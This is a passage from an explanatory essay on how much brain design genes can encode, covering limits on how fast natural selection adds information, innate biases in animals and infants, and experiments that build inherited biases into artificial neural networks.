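Zador thinks the bottleneck may even be an advantage, an idea that researchers have since tested with artificial networks. Rules that serve many parts of the brain must be fairly generic, and generic rules are more likely to work in new situations. He cites the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times as large as ours, as evidence that our genome did not have to be so small. A longer genome has room for more useful information, but selection still has to supply that information and protect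 it from mutation.

### The price of a bit

Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, calculated how many deaths it takes for selection to spread a gene variant through a whole population. Strong selection eliminates more individuals in each generation but needs fewer generations, and he found that the total number of deaths does not depend on the strength of selection. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura later pointed out that this total equals the information gained.

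In Kimura's 1961 calculation, a type that spreads from a fraction p of the population to all of it adds log₂(1/p) bits of information. A type that starts at 1 in 1,024 would add 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that if the population only ever contained two types, selection cannot have created more than one bit, because there were only two possible outcomes.

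A species can only afford as many deaths as it has surplus offspring. If each couple has n children and two survive to reproduce, selection can at best pick out a fraction 2/n, which gives a limit of

log₂(n/2) bits per generation.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995 on how much information a sexually reproducing species can gain per generation. The limit is one bit when parents have four children and three bits when they have sixteen. He counts information in observable traits. If half of a population has blue eyes and half brown, and later everyone has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. All traits share the total, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

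The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. He found that a population can gain around √G bits per generation if it reproduces sexually, where G is the number of positions in the genome, but only about one bit if it relies on mutation alone. In his model each position is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If G is 100 million and each position starts as good or bad at random, an average individual has 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of √G / 2 = 5,000. The fitter half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 4,000 good positions. Sex then shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations, which restores most of the variation for the next round.

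Worden calls the assumption that good positions simply add up absurd. A protein needs the right shape, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness should behave more like a product than a sum. This objection is strong for a complicated new organ, because most of its parts are useless without the others. It is weaker for small adjustments, because adding and multiplying small effects give nearly the same result. Two changes that each raise fitness by 1 per cent together raise it by 2.01 per cent if they multiply and by 2 per cent if they add.

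Worden's own example is also weak because it assumes that the stages of a trait evolve one after another. He imagines a new trait that requires 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of about 130 generations each, so the whole trait takes 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. But in a species with sex, variants in different parts of the genome can spread at the same time and come together in the same descendants. If all ten stages could run in parallel, the trait would take only about 130 generations. The ancient DNA from West Eurasia suggests that selection often does work in parallel, since hundreds of variants rose or fell in frequency over the same period.

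Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the same problem when he tried to derive a limit. In an addendum to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he reported that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his result.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik derived a limit that does not depend on MacKay's assumption about fitness. They define information as the difference between what evolution produces with selection and what it would produce by chance alone. If ψ is the probability of each outcome with selection and φ its probability without, the information is

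D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ).

Suppose a position in the genome has two possible variants, which chance alone would make equally likely. If selection makes one certain, D is one bit. If selection only raises its probability to 90 per cent, D is about 0.53 bits. Selection can therefore store information by making many outcomes slightly more likely, without fixing any of them.

Hledík and colleagues proved that the information about the state of a population can grow in one generation by at most

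k × N × C,

where N is the size of the population, k is 2 for species with two parents, and C measures how unequally individuals reproduce because of their genes. If half the population had 20 per cent more children than average and the other half 20 per cent fewer, C would be about 0.03. The factor N appears because every child in the next generation needs parents, and selection can slightly influence each of those draws. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, which in effect assumes strong selection, the least efficient kind.

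With a value of 0.03 and an effective population of 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that this rate could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The table applies both limits to human history, assuming 27 years per generation and 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees.

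| Period | Generations | At 1 bit per generation | At 600 bits per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees | 222,000 | 28 kilobytes | 17 megabytes |
| Last 10,000 years | 370 | 46 bytes | 28 kilobytes |

Seventeen megabytes would be about a fifth of the functional genome, so the looser limit leaves room for much new brain design since the split. Worden argues from his stricter limit that there was very little. Animal brains have evolved for over 500 million years and the human brain has been growing rapidly for only about 2 million, so he estimates that we share about 99 per cent of our brain design with other primates. His limit is too doubtful to prove this, but Zador reaches a similar view from anatomy. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle absent in a mouse.

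The looser limit needs a correction for the last 10,000 years, because farming made populations much larger. If the effective population had been a million throughout, the limit would rise to nearly 3 megabytes, which is still less than half a per cent of the genome's capacity.

The ancient DNA suggests that the actual gain was far smaller. A typical strongly selected variant could have risen to 33 per cent when it would have stayed at 10 per cent without selection. By the formula for D, that is a gain of about 0.3 bits. If all 479 of the strong signals contributed this much, the total would be about 140 bits, and many of them concern blood and immunity. The rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the genetic score for intelligence tests adds only 0.4 bits, because shifting a bell curve by d standard deviations adds d²/(2 ln 2) bits.

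Bits measure how far selection narrowed the possible outcomes, and a few bits can have a large effect. A single changed base can disable microcephalin and leave a child with a much smaller brain. The limits therefore don't rule out a small genetic change that altered how people learn, but they make it very unlikely that evolution added a detailed new design for reading or mathematics in the last 10,000 years.

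## What learning biases do genes build in?

The genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram of the human brain, but it can easily hold rules that make an animal act sensibly on its first day or learn some things faster than others. Researchers find out which rules it contains by testing animals and babies before they have had a chance to learn, or by rearing animals without the relevant experience.

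### Behaviour without lessons

When a zebrafish larva sees its surroundings drift to one side, it turns and swims the same way, which keeps it in place in a moving stream. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, tested whether this response requires experience. They kept larvae in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day, while the nervous system was forming. The drug prevented both learning and the spontaneous activity that many neuroscientists think tunes young circuits. After the drug washed out, the fish turned the correct way 75 to 90 per cent of the time. Undrugged larvae raised in darkness were correct 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 96.7 per cent for normal larvae, and were nearly as accurate on their first trial.

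The drugged fish swam less than half as often as normal ones, though bodily defects may explain part of that. Visual experience also strengthens the response. According to *Experience-dependent development of visual sensitivity in larval zebrafish*, the response grew stronger between the fifth and seventh days in larvae that had been able to see, but hardly changed in those that had not.

Mammals inherit complicated behaviour too. Zador gives the example of deer mice. Different species dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In 2013 Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed two of the species and found three places in the genome that affect the length of the entrance tunnel and one that affects whether the mouse digs an escape tunnel.

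Zador compares a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth with one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning. If both end up equally good, the first has an advantage because more of its young survive the month. Animals still benefit from learning when conditions change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where this year's fruit is.

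Barabási argues in Harvard MCB's *Innate or Earned?* that genes hardwire most circuits, in people as well as fish. Human brains finish developing after birth, so a skill that appears at six months can look learned when it came from growth that would have happened anyway. But a zebrafish larva has only about 100,000 neurons, and its genome can hold far more information per connection than ours. The experiment shows that genes can build a working reflex, but it doesn't show that they hardwire most circuits in the human brain.

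### Where newborns look

Genes can also influence learning by directing attention. *Face detection mechanisms* cites evidence that human babies prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth, and that chicks and tortoises do so before they have seen any face. Because most babies in such studies had already had hours to look at their parents, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, showed the same pictures to human newborns and to newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. One picture showed a human face and the other a meaningless pattern with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The babies looked longer at the face, and the chicks tended to walk towards it.

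The preference for faces is crude enough that chicks are as attracted to a stuffed polecat, a predator, as to a stuffed hen. Rosa Salva and colleagues explain this with a two-mechanism theory. An inborn detector called CONSPEC responds to little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. It keeps the young animal looking at faces, and a separate mechanism, CONLERN, then learns to recognize particular individuals. The detector takes up very little of the genome, but it ensures that a baby spends many hours looking at faces.

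The evidence for a detector specific to faces is weaker in human babies than in chicks. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns like any pattern that has more high-contrast elements in its upper half, as faces do. Chicks, however, prefer faces even when the alternative is equally top-heavy.

The evidence from monkeys conflicts. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that grew up without seeing a face for several months and still preferred pictures of faces, human or monkey. Their preference then narrowed to whichever kind they saw. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques without faces and found no such preference. These monkeys looked mostly at hands, and they lacked the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, though they had patches for other categories. Even if monkeys are born with an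 interest in faces, the face patches seem to need experience to develop.

Genes may also shape learning by controlling the timing of growth. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour. MIT's *Babies’ poor vision may help organize visual brain pathways* reports that artificial networks trained on similarly degraded video developed units resembling cells in the brain's visual pathway for fast movement. If brains work the same way, genes need not specify that pathway in detail, because a slowly maturing eye would help create it.

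### Objects, numbers and helpers

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that babies also start with some knowledge of how the world works. Her theory of core knowledge describes a few separate inborn systems, including ones for objects, number and agents (beings that act for a purpose). The object system leads babies to expect things to hold together and move along unbroken paths. Researchers usually test such claims by measuring how long babies look, assuming that they look longer at what surprises them.

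In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. When the babies lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces. The babies looked longer at the pieces, as if they had expected one rod. But in 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues ran the same test on newborns, who looked longer at the whole rod. So the expectation either matures or is learned in the first months, which leave plenty of time for learning. Nature Asia's *Infants can visually categorize objects at two months* (2026) reports that babies may sort objects into visual categories by that age.

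Chicks again allow a cleaner test. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) let each chick become attached to an object, then hid the object behind one of two screens. The chicks had never seen anything hidden before, yet they went to the screen that was high or wide enough to conceal the object. They had had no chance to learn this, so evolution can evidently build in an expectation about solid objects. We can only infer whether it did so in people.

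In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of a fixed number of syllables to newborns about two days old. The babies looked longer at pictures with the same number of shapes, which suggests that they have a rough sense of quantity across hearing and sight. A more famous claim is that babies can add. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds one doll, hid it behind a screen, and then placed a second doll behind the screen in full view. The babies looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two. Ann Wakeley and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2000. A 2017 meta-analysis combined the results of many such studies and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect is therefore probably real, but longer looking doesn't necessarily mean that babies do arithmetic.

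A well-known finding about agents has replicated less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character struggling up a hill, a second that helped it and a third that pushed it down. When offered the second and third characters, 26 of 28 babies reached for the helper. In a later coordinated replication across 37 laboratories, about 49 per cent chose the helper, no better than chance. The replication used videos instead of a live puppet show, which might matter, but a strong inborn preference should survive that change. The evidence for core knowledge is fairly good for objects and rough quantities, but weak for moral judgments.

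### Fears that come easily

An inborn bias can also make some associations easier to learn than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water that set off a light and a click when they drank it. Rats that were then made ill learned to avoid the flavour, while rats that received an electric shock learned to avoid the light and click. Although both groups had encountered the same cues, each linked its illness or pain to the kind of cue more likely to cause it in nature.

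Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1990) found something similar with fear. They showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake video became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower video did not become afraid of flowers. To test whether snakes were just easier to notice, Cook and Mineka also had monkeys use the same images to work out where food was. The monkeys learned equally fast with snakes and flowers, so the advantage of snakes was specific to fear.

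The human evidence is weaker. In a 2018 review, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found little evidence that people are slower to unlearn a laboratory-induced fear of snakes or spiders than of harmless things. Any difference is also hard to interpret, because adults in such experiments have heard stories about snakes all their lives.

### Language and the missing evidence

The most disputed candidate is language. A child who hears pairs such as "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could infer either that questions move the first "is" to the front or that they move the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results only in longer sentences such as "The dog that is barking is hungry", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?". In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to form questions from sentences like this.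 The children made many mistakes, but they never made the error that the first rule produces.

Children can hardly have learned this from examples that fit one rule but not the other. Julie Legate and Charles Yang (2002) searched transcripts of adults talking to children and found that fewer than one question in a thousand was such an example. Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus concludes that if the data are not enough to identify the right rule, something in the child must guide them to it.

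Every learner needs some bias to generalize beyond its data, but researchers disagree about whether the bias people are born with is specific to language. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011) gave a statistical learner speech addressed to a child and had it choose between grammars with and without nested phrases. It chose nested phrases, although it started with no preference for them beyond a general preference for simplicity. But the researchers had supplied both kinds of grammar in advance. When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained standard neural networks only on text of the speech children hear, the networks tended towards the wrong rule for forming yes/no questions, which was to move the first auxiliary verb. This shows that the input isn't enough for every learner to find the right rule, but it doesn't prove that people have an inborn grammar, because text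 leaves out what a child sees and wants.

Few deaf people in Nicaragua had met one another until a school in Managua brought deaf children together in 1977. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, without much success, and the children began to develop a sign language. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked 30 signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans gesturing as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the first generation of signers mostly did the same. Signers who joined later usually made one sign for rolling and another for descending. Separate signs, like words, can be recombined to describe rolling uphill or sliding down.

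The adults did not do this, so the younger children must have contributed it themselves. But the change took a community and several intakes of pupils. Weak biases can have large effects when a language passes through many learners. In an experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008), each participant learned an artificial vocabulary from the previous participant's answers, including the mistakes. Within ten rounds the words had acquired a regular internal structure that nobody had set out to create. Those participants were adults who already had a language, so the experiment shows that transmission can add structure but doesn't show what learners need to start with.

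### Cortex that can change jobs

Other experiments suggest that much of the brain is a general learner. In the late 1980s Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and formed a similar map. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur (2000) tested what the animals perceived. They rewired only one hemisphere and taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light then appeared where only the rewired hemisphere received signals from it, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

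Blindness provides a natural version of this experiment, since the visual cortex of blind people takes on other work. The area can even become essential to that work. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged this area, although she could still feel the dots. Ordinary experience also affects the brain's wiring. Champalimaud Foundation's *Different Visual Experiences Give Rise to Different Neural Wiring* (2026) reports that connections running back from higher visual areas to earlier ones reflect what an animal has seen.

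The cortex looks much the same throughout, too. Most of it has six layers with similar types of cell, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it carries out the same basic operation. On this view, one area processes sight and another sound because they receive different inputs.

These findings do not show that the brain is a blank slate. The ferrets' rewired maps were less orderly than normal ones, so auditory cortex was not a perfect substitute. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023) argue that such cases reveal abilities the tissue already had rather than a switch to a new function. In blind people, the reused cortex keeps much of its usual layout. Job van den Hurk and colleagues (2017) played sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and scenes to people blind from birth. The resulting pattern of activity on the underside of the brain resembled the one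 that pictures produce in sighted people. The layout seems to follow connections that do not depend on sight.

Genes also mark out cortical areas before any input arrives. In 1999 Emily Miyashita-Lin and colleagues found that the usual differences in gene activity between areas still appeared in mutant mice whose thalamus never connects to the cortex. A uniform circuit can still have built-in learning biases, as convolutional networks do.

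### A teacher inside the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory that allows for both a flexible cortex and elaborate instincts. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless until experience has shaped them, though genes still specify its layout and learning rules. The steering subsystem works from birth, running reflexes and sending the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

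Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist, proposed in 2016 that evolution gave different brain areas different training targets, and he now builds on Byrnes's theory. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he explains that a reward for survival would come too late to teach anything, so evolution had to reward things that lead to it, such as warmth, play and company. With different rewards, similar learning machinery can lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and people to learn to deceive their peers.

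Genes cannot refer to ideas that a brain has yet to learn, such as the idea of a particular scientist whom someone admires and feels shame in front of. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link learned ideas to inborn reactions, as when the word "spider" sets off an inborn alarm. Each circuit learns to predict something that the steering subsystem is about to do.

Take social approval. Suppose that genes wire up a detector below the cortex that fires when three dark blobs on an oval come close and something touches the baby gently. It gives a small reward and keeps the baby's eyes on the face. Meanwhile the cortex, which now sees a great many faces, learns patterns that the genes do not contain, such as a smile or a warm tone of voice. A Thought Assessor adds up whichever of these patterns are active, each with its own weight, to predict whether the innate signal will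 come. In a simplified version, it corrects each weight after every event:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + 0.1 × (signal − prediction) × xᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if pattern i was active and 0 if it was not. All the weights start at zero. If a warm voice comes just before the signal, its weight rises to 0.1 the first time and 0.19 the second, and after 20 such events it is about 0.88. The curtains are there whether or not anyone is being friendly, so their weight ends up near zero. Eventually a warm voice from the next room produces nearly the full prediction, with no face in sight. Years later, a written compliment can do the same.

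If this were the only rule, praise over the telephone would gradually lose its effect, because the innate signal never follows it and the weights would fall again. Byrnes therefore supposes that the steering subsystem sometimes uses the prediction in place of the signal. The theory needs this extra step, which makes the circuitry harder to identify.

A computer program can use a crude cue to learn a better detector. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) gave a program one built-in cue, an object that sets another object moving. The object causing the motion is usually a hand, so the program used these events to learn what hands look like. Since people tend to look at what they are handling, it could then use faces and hands together to learn which way a person was looking.

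The best evidence from real brains comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which signal unexpected reward, respond when a note comes out closer to or further from the memorised song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals are suppressed and it sings its current version of the song. Byrnes adds in *Reward Is Not Enough* that the circuits choosing the notes need a different signal from the circuits deciding whether to practise at all, because otherwise every wrong note would teach the bird to give up singing.

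Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He told Patel that circuits wired without learning need cells with distinctive molecules so that the right ones connect, while the cortex can repeat one design. The finding fits the theory, but those regions also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, which might require many cell types even if the brain learned nothing.

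### Do rewards explain fast learning?

Marblestone and Byrnes disagree about how much of the human advantage comes from rewards. Patel suggested to Marblestone that good reward functions could make people efficient learners while taking up little of the genome, because each might be as short as a line of code. Marblestone agreed, and he thinks machine learning uses targets that are too simple, such as predicting the next word, while evolution may have produced a whole curriculum.

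Byrnes, in a comment on his essay *We need a field of reward function design*, wrote that people can do many things that language models cannot, but "not because of their reward functions". He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for an extremely capable machine, because rewards mostly determine what a learner becomes good at. If engineers reward a game-playing program for losing, it becomes an expert at losing. He allows that a learner may need curiosity, and perhaps an inborn interest in speech, to get started. He points out that people with very different social instincts, including psychopaths, can master language and science. This is evidence that a learner doesn't need a full set of social rewards, though such people may still have simpler drives, such as an interest in voices.

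Rewards may not be able to carry most of the information. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing*, Byrnes compares a reward to being told only that an essay was bad, which gives the writer little idea of what to change. An error in predicting a scene, by contrast, can show which part of the prediction was wrong. Rewards may therefore save data mainly by leading a child to useful experiences, while other learning mechanisms extract the detail from them. This could still save a lot of data, as the face detector suggests.

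A detailed map of a mammal's brain would show how many distinct teaching signals the brain has and which areas receive them. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own compartments of the fly's learning centre, which gives some support to the curriculum Marblestone proposes. If most of the mammalian cortex turned out to receive the same few signals, that curriculum would look much less likely.

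Byrnes's claim that the cortex is useless at first needs to be tested on newborns. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from babies one to four days old and concluded that face-like patterns already engage the cortex, but the babies may have learned this in their first few days. In *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019) found that part of the amygdala responded more to a stuffed hen than to a scrambled one in chicks that had never seen either. Marblestone counts parts of the amygdala among the areas that learn, so the theory may be wrong about which parts of the brain learn and which parts teach them. The zebrafish experiment would be more decisive in a mammal, but blocking all nerve impulses during development has so far killed mammals at birth.

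Researchers could test the two views on rewards by switching off one innate signal in young animals and measuring how much experience the animals then need to learn a range of tasks. Marblestone's view predicts that they would need more experience even for tasks that the signal does not directly reward, while Byrnes's predicts that they would learn different things, but at about the same speed as normal.

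## What happens when machines start with built-in biases?

Researchers can build a bias into one of two otherwise identical artificial networks and measure how much sooner that network learns. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on babies, raising one group with an inborn bias and another without it. With networks, researchers can also measure the resources needed to obtain the bias, which is very hard to do for evolution.

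### How learning guides evolution

An early experiment of this kind shows how learning could help selection find a useful brain design that it would almost never reach alone. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. One combination of settings gave an advantage, and the other 1,048,575 were equally useless. Each connection had its own gene, which could fix it in the correct setting (1), fix it in the wrong setting (0), or leave the organism to set it during its life (?).

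The learning was crude. On each trial an organism set all its switches at random, and if it happened to hit the good combination, it kept it. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the remaining details. There were 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials, and an organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000,

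where i is the trial on which it succeeded. An organism born with every setting correct scored 20, and one that never succeeded scored 1.

Without question marks, a population of 1,000 would need about a thousand generations to produce the good combination once by chance. The organism that had it would then mate with a partner that had about half its settings wrong, so their offspring would almost certainly lose the combination. Hinton and Nowlan never saw a population solve the problem this way.

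When question marks were allowed, a quarter of the first generation's genes were 1s, a quarter were 0s and half were question marks. The chance that an organism had no 0s was 0.75²⁰, or about three in 1,000. Such an organism typically had 13 question marks, which allow 8,192 combinations, so 1,000 trials gave it about an 11 per cent chance of success. With only ten question marks, the chance was 62 per cent. Organisms that were partly right therefore had more offspring on average, whereas without learning they would have done no better than the rest. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

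Selection then favoured organisms with less to learn, because they succeeded sooner. Harvey calculated that average fitness was 7.9 for organisms with ten switches to learn and 11.6 for those with nine, so one more correct gene gave an organism nearly 50% more offspring. Correct genes spread, and wrong ones disappeared within about 20 generations. Through this process, called the Baldwin effect, learning influenced which genes spread even though no organism passed on what it had learned. A parent that had set ten switches correctly still gave its offspring question marks.

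The organism has to recognise success, or it would keep flipping its switches. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must evolve first, so in their model an inborn signal of success comes before the inborn skill. This fits the idea that genes train the brain through rewards.

### Why some settings stay learned

In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the question marks still made up about 45 per cent of the genes when the population settled down. They attributed this to weak selection, since an organism with only a few question marks finds the right settings almost at once. Replacing the last question mark with a 1 raises fitness from 19.96 to 20, an advantage of 0.2 per cent.

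Harvey found that chance contributed too. The first organism to succeed has so many descendants that at least half of the population's genes usually come from it within ten generations. Its question marks spread along with its correct genes, even where a 1 would have been slightly better. Random fluctuations then remove the remaining variety, and the 1 disappears from some positions. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene ended up as a question mark in every organism. However, the final share of question marks was only 6 to 20 per cent, and he could not explain the higher figure in the original.

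A skill can therefore remain learned rather than become innate even if flexibility isn't useful for it. It may simply be easy to learn, or an accident in the population's history may have kept it from becoming innate.

Cooperation can also help selection in this way. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, replaced learning with groups of four organisms. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20. Selection pressure weakened at 16 because a group of such organisms already succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

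These simulations show that the Baldwin effect is possible, but not how often it happened in nature. Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem in which a nearly correct brain was worthless without learning. If partly correct brains were usually somewhat useful even without learning, selection could have improved them step by step, and the effect would matter much less.

### A large network grown from a small one

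In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network to generate a larger one, imitating a genome too small to list the brain's connections. The small network takes the binary labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the larger network.

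The researchers trained the large network on a task for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as its few parameters allowed. This imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, they tested a newly generated large network before any training. Random guessing would be correct 10 per cent of the time on both of the tasks below.

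| Task | Parameters in the small network | Compression | Correct before any practice | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 613 | 1,038-fold | about 80% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths in the digit network, its initial score fell to chance, so the small network had captured something about the wiring and not just a suitable range of strengths. The method also worked for video games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network with 3.3 million parameters, compressed about 3,500-fold, played its first game almost as well as a trained network.

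To the researchers' surprise, the networks trained on photographs did not learn faster. They started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had already reached that score. In this experiment, inheritance gave the networks a head start on one task but did not improve how they learned.

Whether the head start helped with other tasks depended on what the network had learned. A network that inherited digit recognition learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The photograph network did much better on house numbers. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through the data, while a network that started with the trained photograph weights needed about one. The compressed version did equally well with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on. When networks inherited only the first layer, the compressed version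 reached 50 per cent correct in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed copy. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Early layers usually respond to simple features such as edges, which are useful in any picture, while late layers are specific to the original categories.

Compression also prevented some poor solutions. Networks controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to make it slide on its back or tumble on its head, which earned a good reward. Networks generated from one about a fifth as large made it run normally. With gravity increased by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, while the others took much longer. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome can be an advantage because it favours generic rules.

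The head start took a lot of computation to produce. For the photographs, each of the 500 rounds included ten passes through the training images, or 5,000 in all. That is worthwhile only if many networks start from the same small one, as animals of one species start from nearly the same genome. The method also feeds learned connection strengths back into the artificial genome, which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that natural selection would have a similar effect over a longer time.

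They report that compression also works on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but even 3,500-fold compression is far less than the human genome would need.

### Evolving a network that learns fast

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, kept learned weights out of the inheritance. In every generation their networks trained on a task, and the ones that did best after training became parents. The offspring received the weights that a parent had before its training, with a little random noise added. (Midler and Pan Vazquez wrongly group Hinton and Nowlan's simulation with models that pass on what organisms learned.)

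One task was to learn facts about living things. Given "canary" and "can", for instance, a network had to answer that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Networks that had not evolved needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to exceed 99 per cent accuracy, while those evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, however, the evolved networks were no better than random ones. This was the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues had found, which was a better start but no faster learning. An inherited bias can therefore be invisible at birth. In studies of newborns, a baby that shows no sign of a skill may still have inherited something that makes the skill easy to learn.

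The study gives only limited support to the idea that evolution reduces how much data learners need. Every network saw the same facts, so the evolved ones needed fewer repetitions rather than fewer examples. They also evolved on the facts they later learned, so it is unclear whether they would learn anything else quickly.

The gain may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the weights grew larger. The first networks had weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and very small weights can make such a network slow to start learning. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 for 4,000 generations would spread the weights by about 0.63 even without selection. Shuvaev and colleagues found that their digit network learned much faster than usual even after they shuffled its weights, so the size of the weights can matter regardless of their arrangement. Comparing the evolved networks with random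 ones whose weights were equally large would show how much of the gain came from selection.

Evolution also required far more training than it saved each learner. If each generation had 100 networks and each trained for 100 passes, evolution used 40 million passes to save about 1,450 per learner. Nearly 28,000 learners would have to benefit before the total saving exceeded the training used to evolve the networks. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about five steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained ones. Selection alone and ordinary training alone each solved that task perfectly, so there is no sign yet that this method works beyond very small problems.

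### A bias acquired through practice

Another way to give a network a bias is to train it on many invented problems. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) using formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They generated the training languages from a statistical model that assigns higher probability to languages whose rules have shorter definitions.

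In each of 25,000 rounds, a copy of the network trained on one of these languages and was then tested on new strings from it. McCoy and Griffiths used the copy's errors to adjust the original's starting weights so that later copies would learn better. The finished network could learn an unfamiliar language from as few as ten strings. On their tests, it did far better than ordinary networks and about as well as a program that used the simplicity prior explicitly.

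In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues argue that the network had acquired a good starting point, not a prior. In Bayesian learning, the prior counts against complicated explanations for as long as learning continues, whereas starting weights influence only where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for 55, the network overfitted on all 56 test languages, meaning that it fitted the training strings more and more closely but became worse at predicting others.

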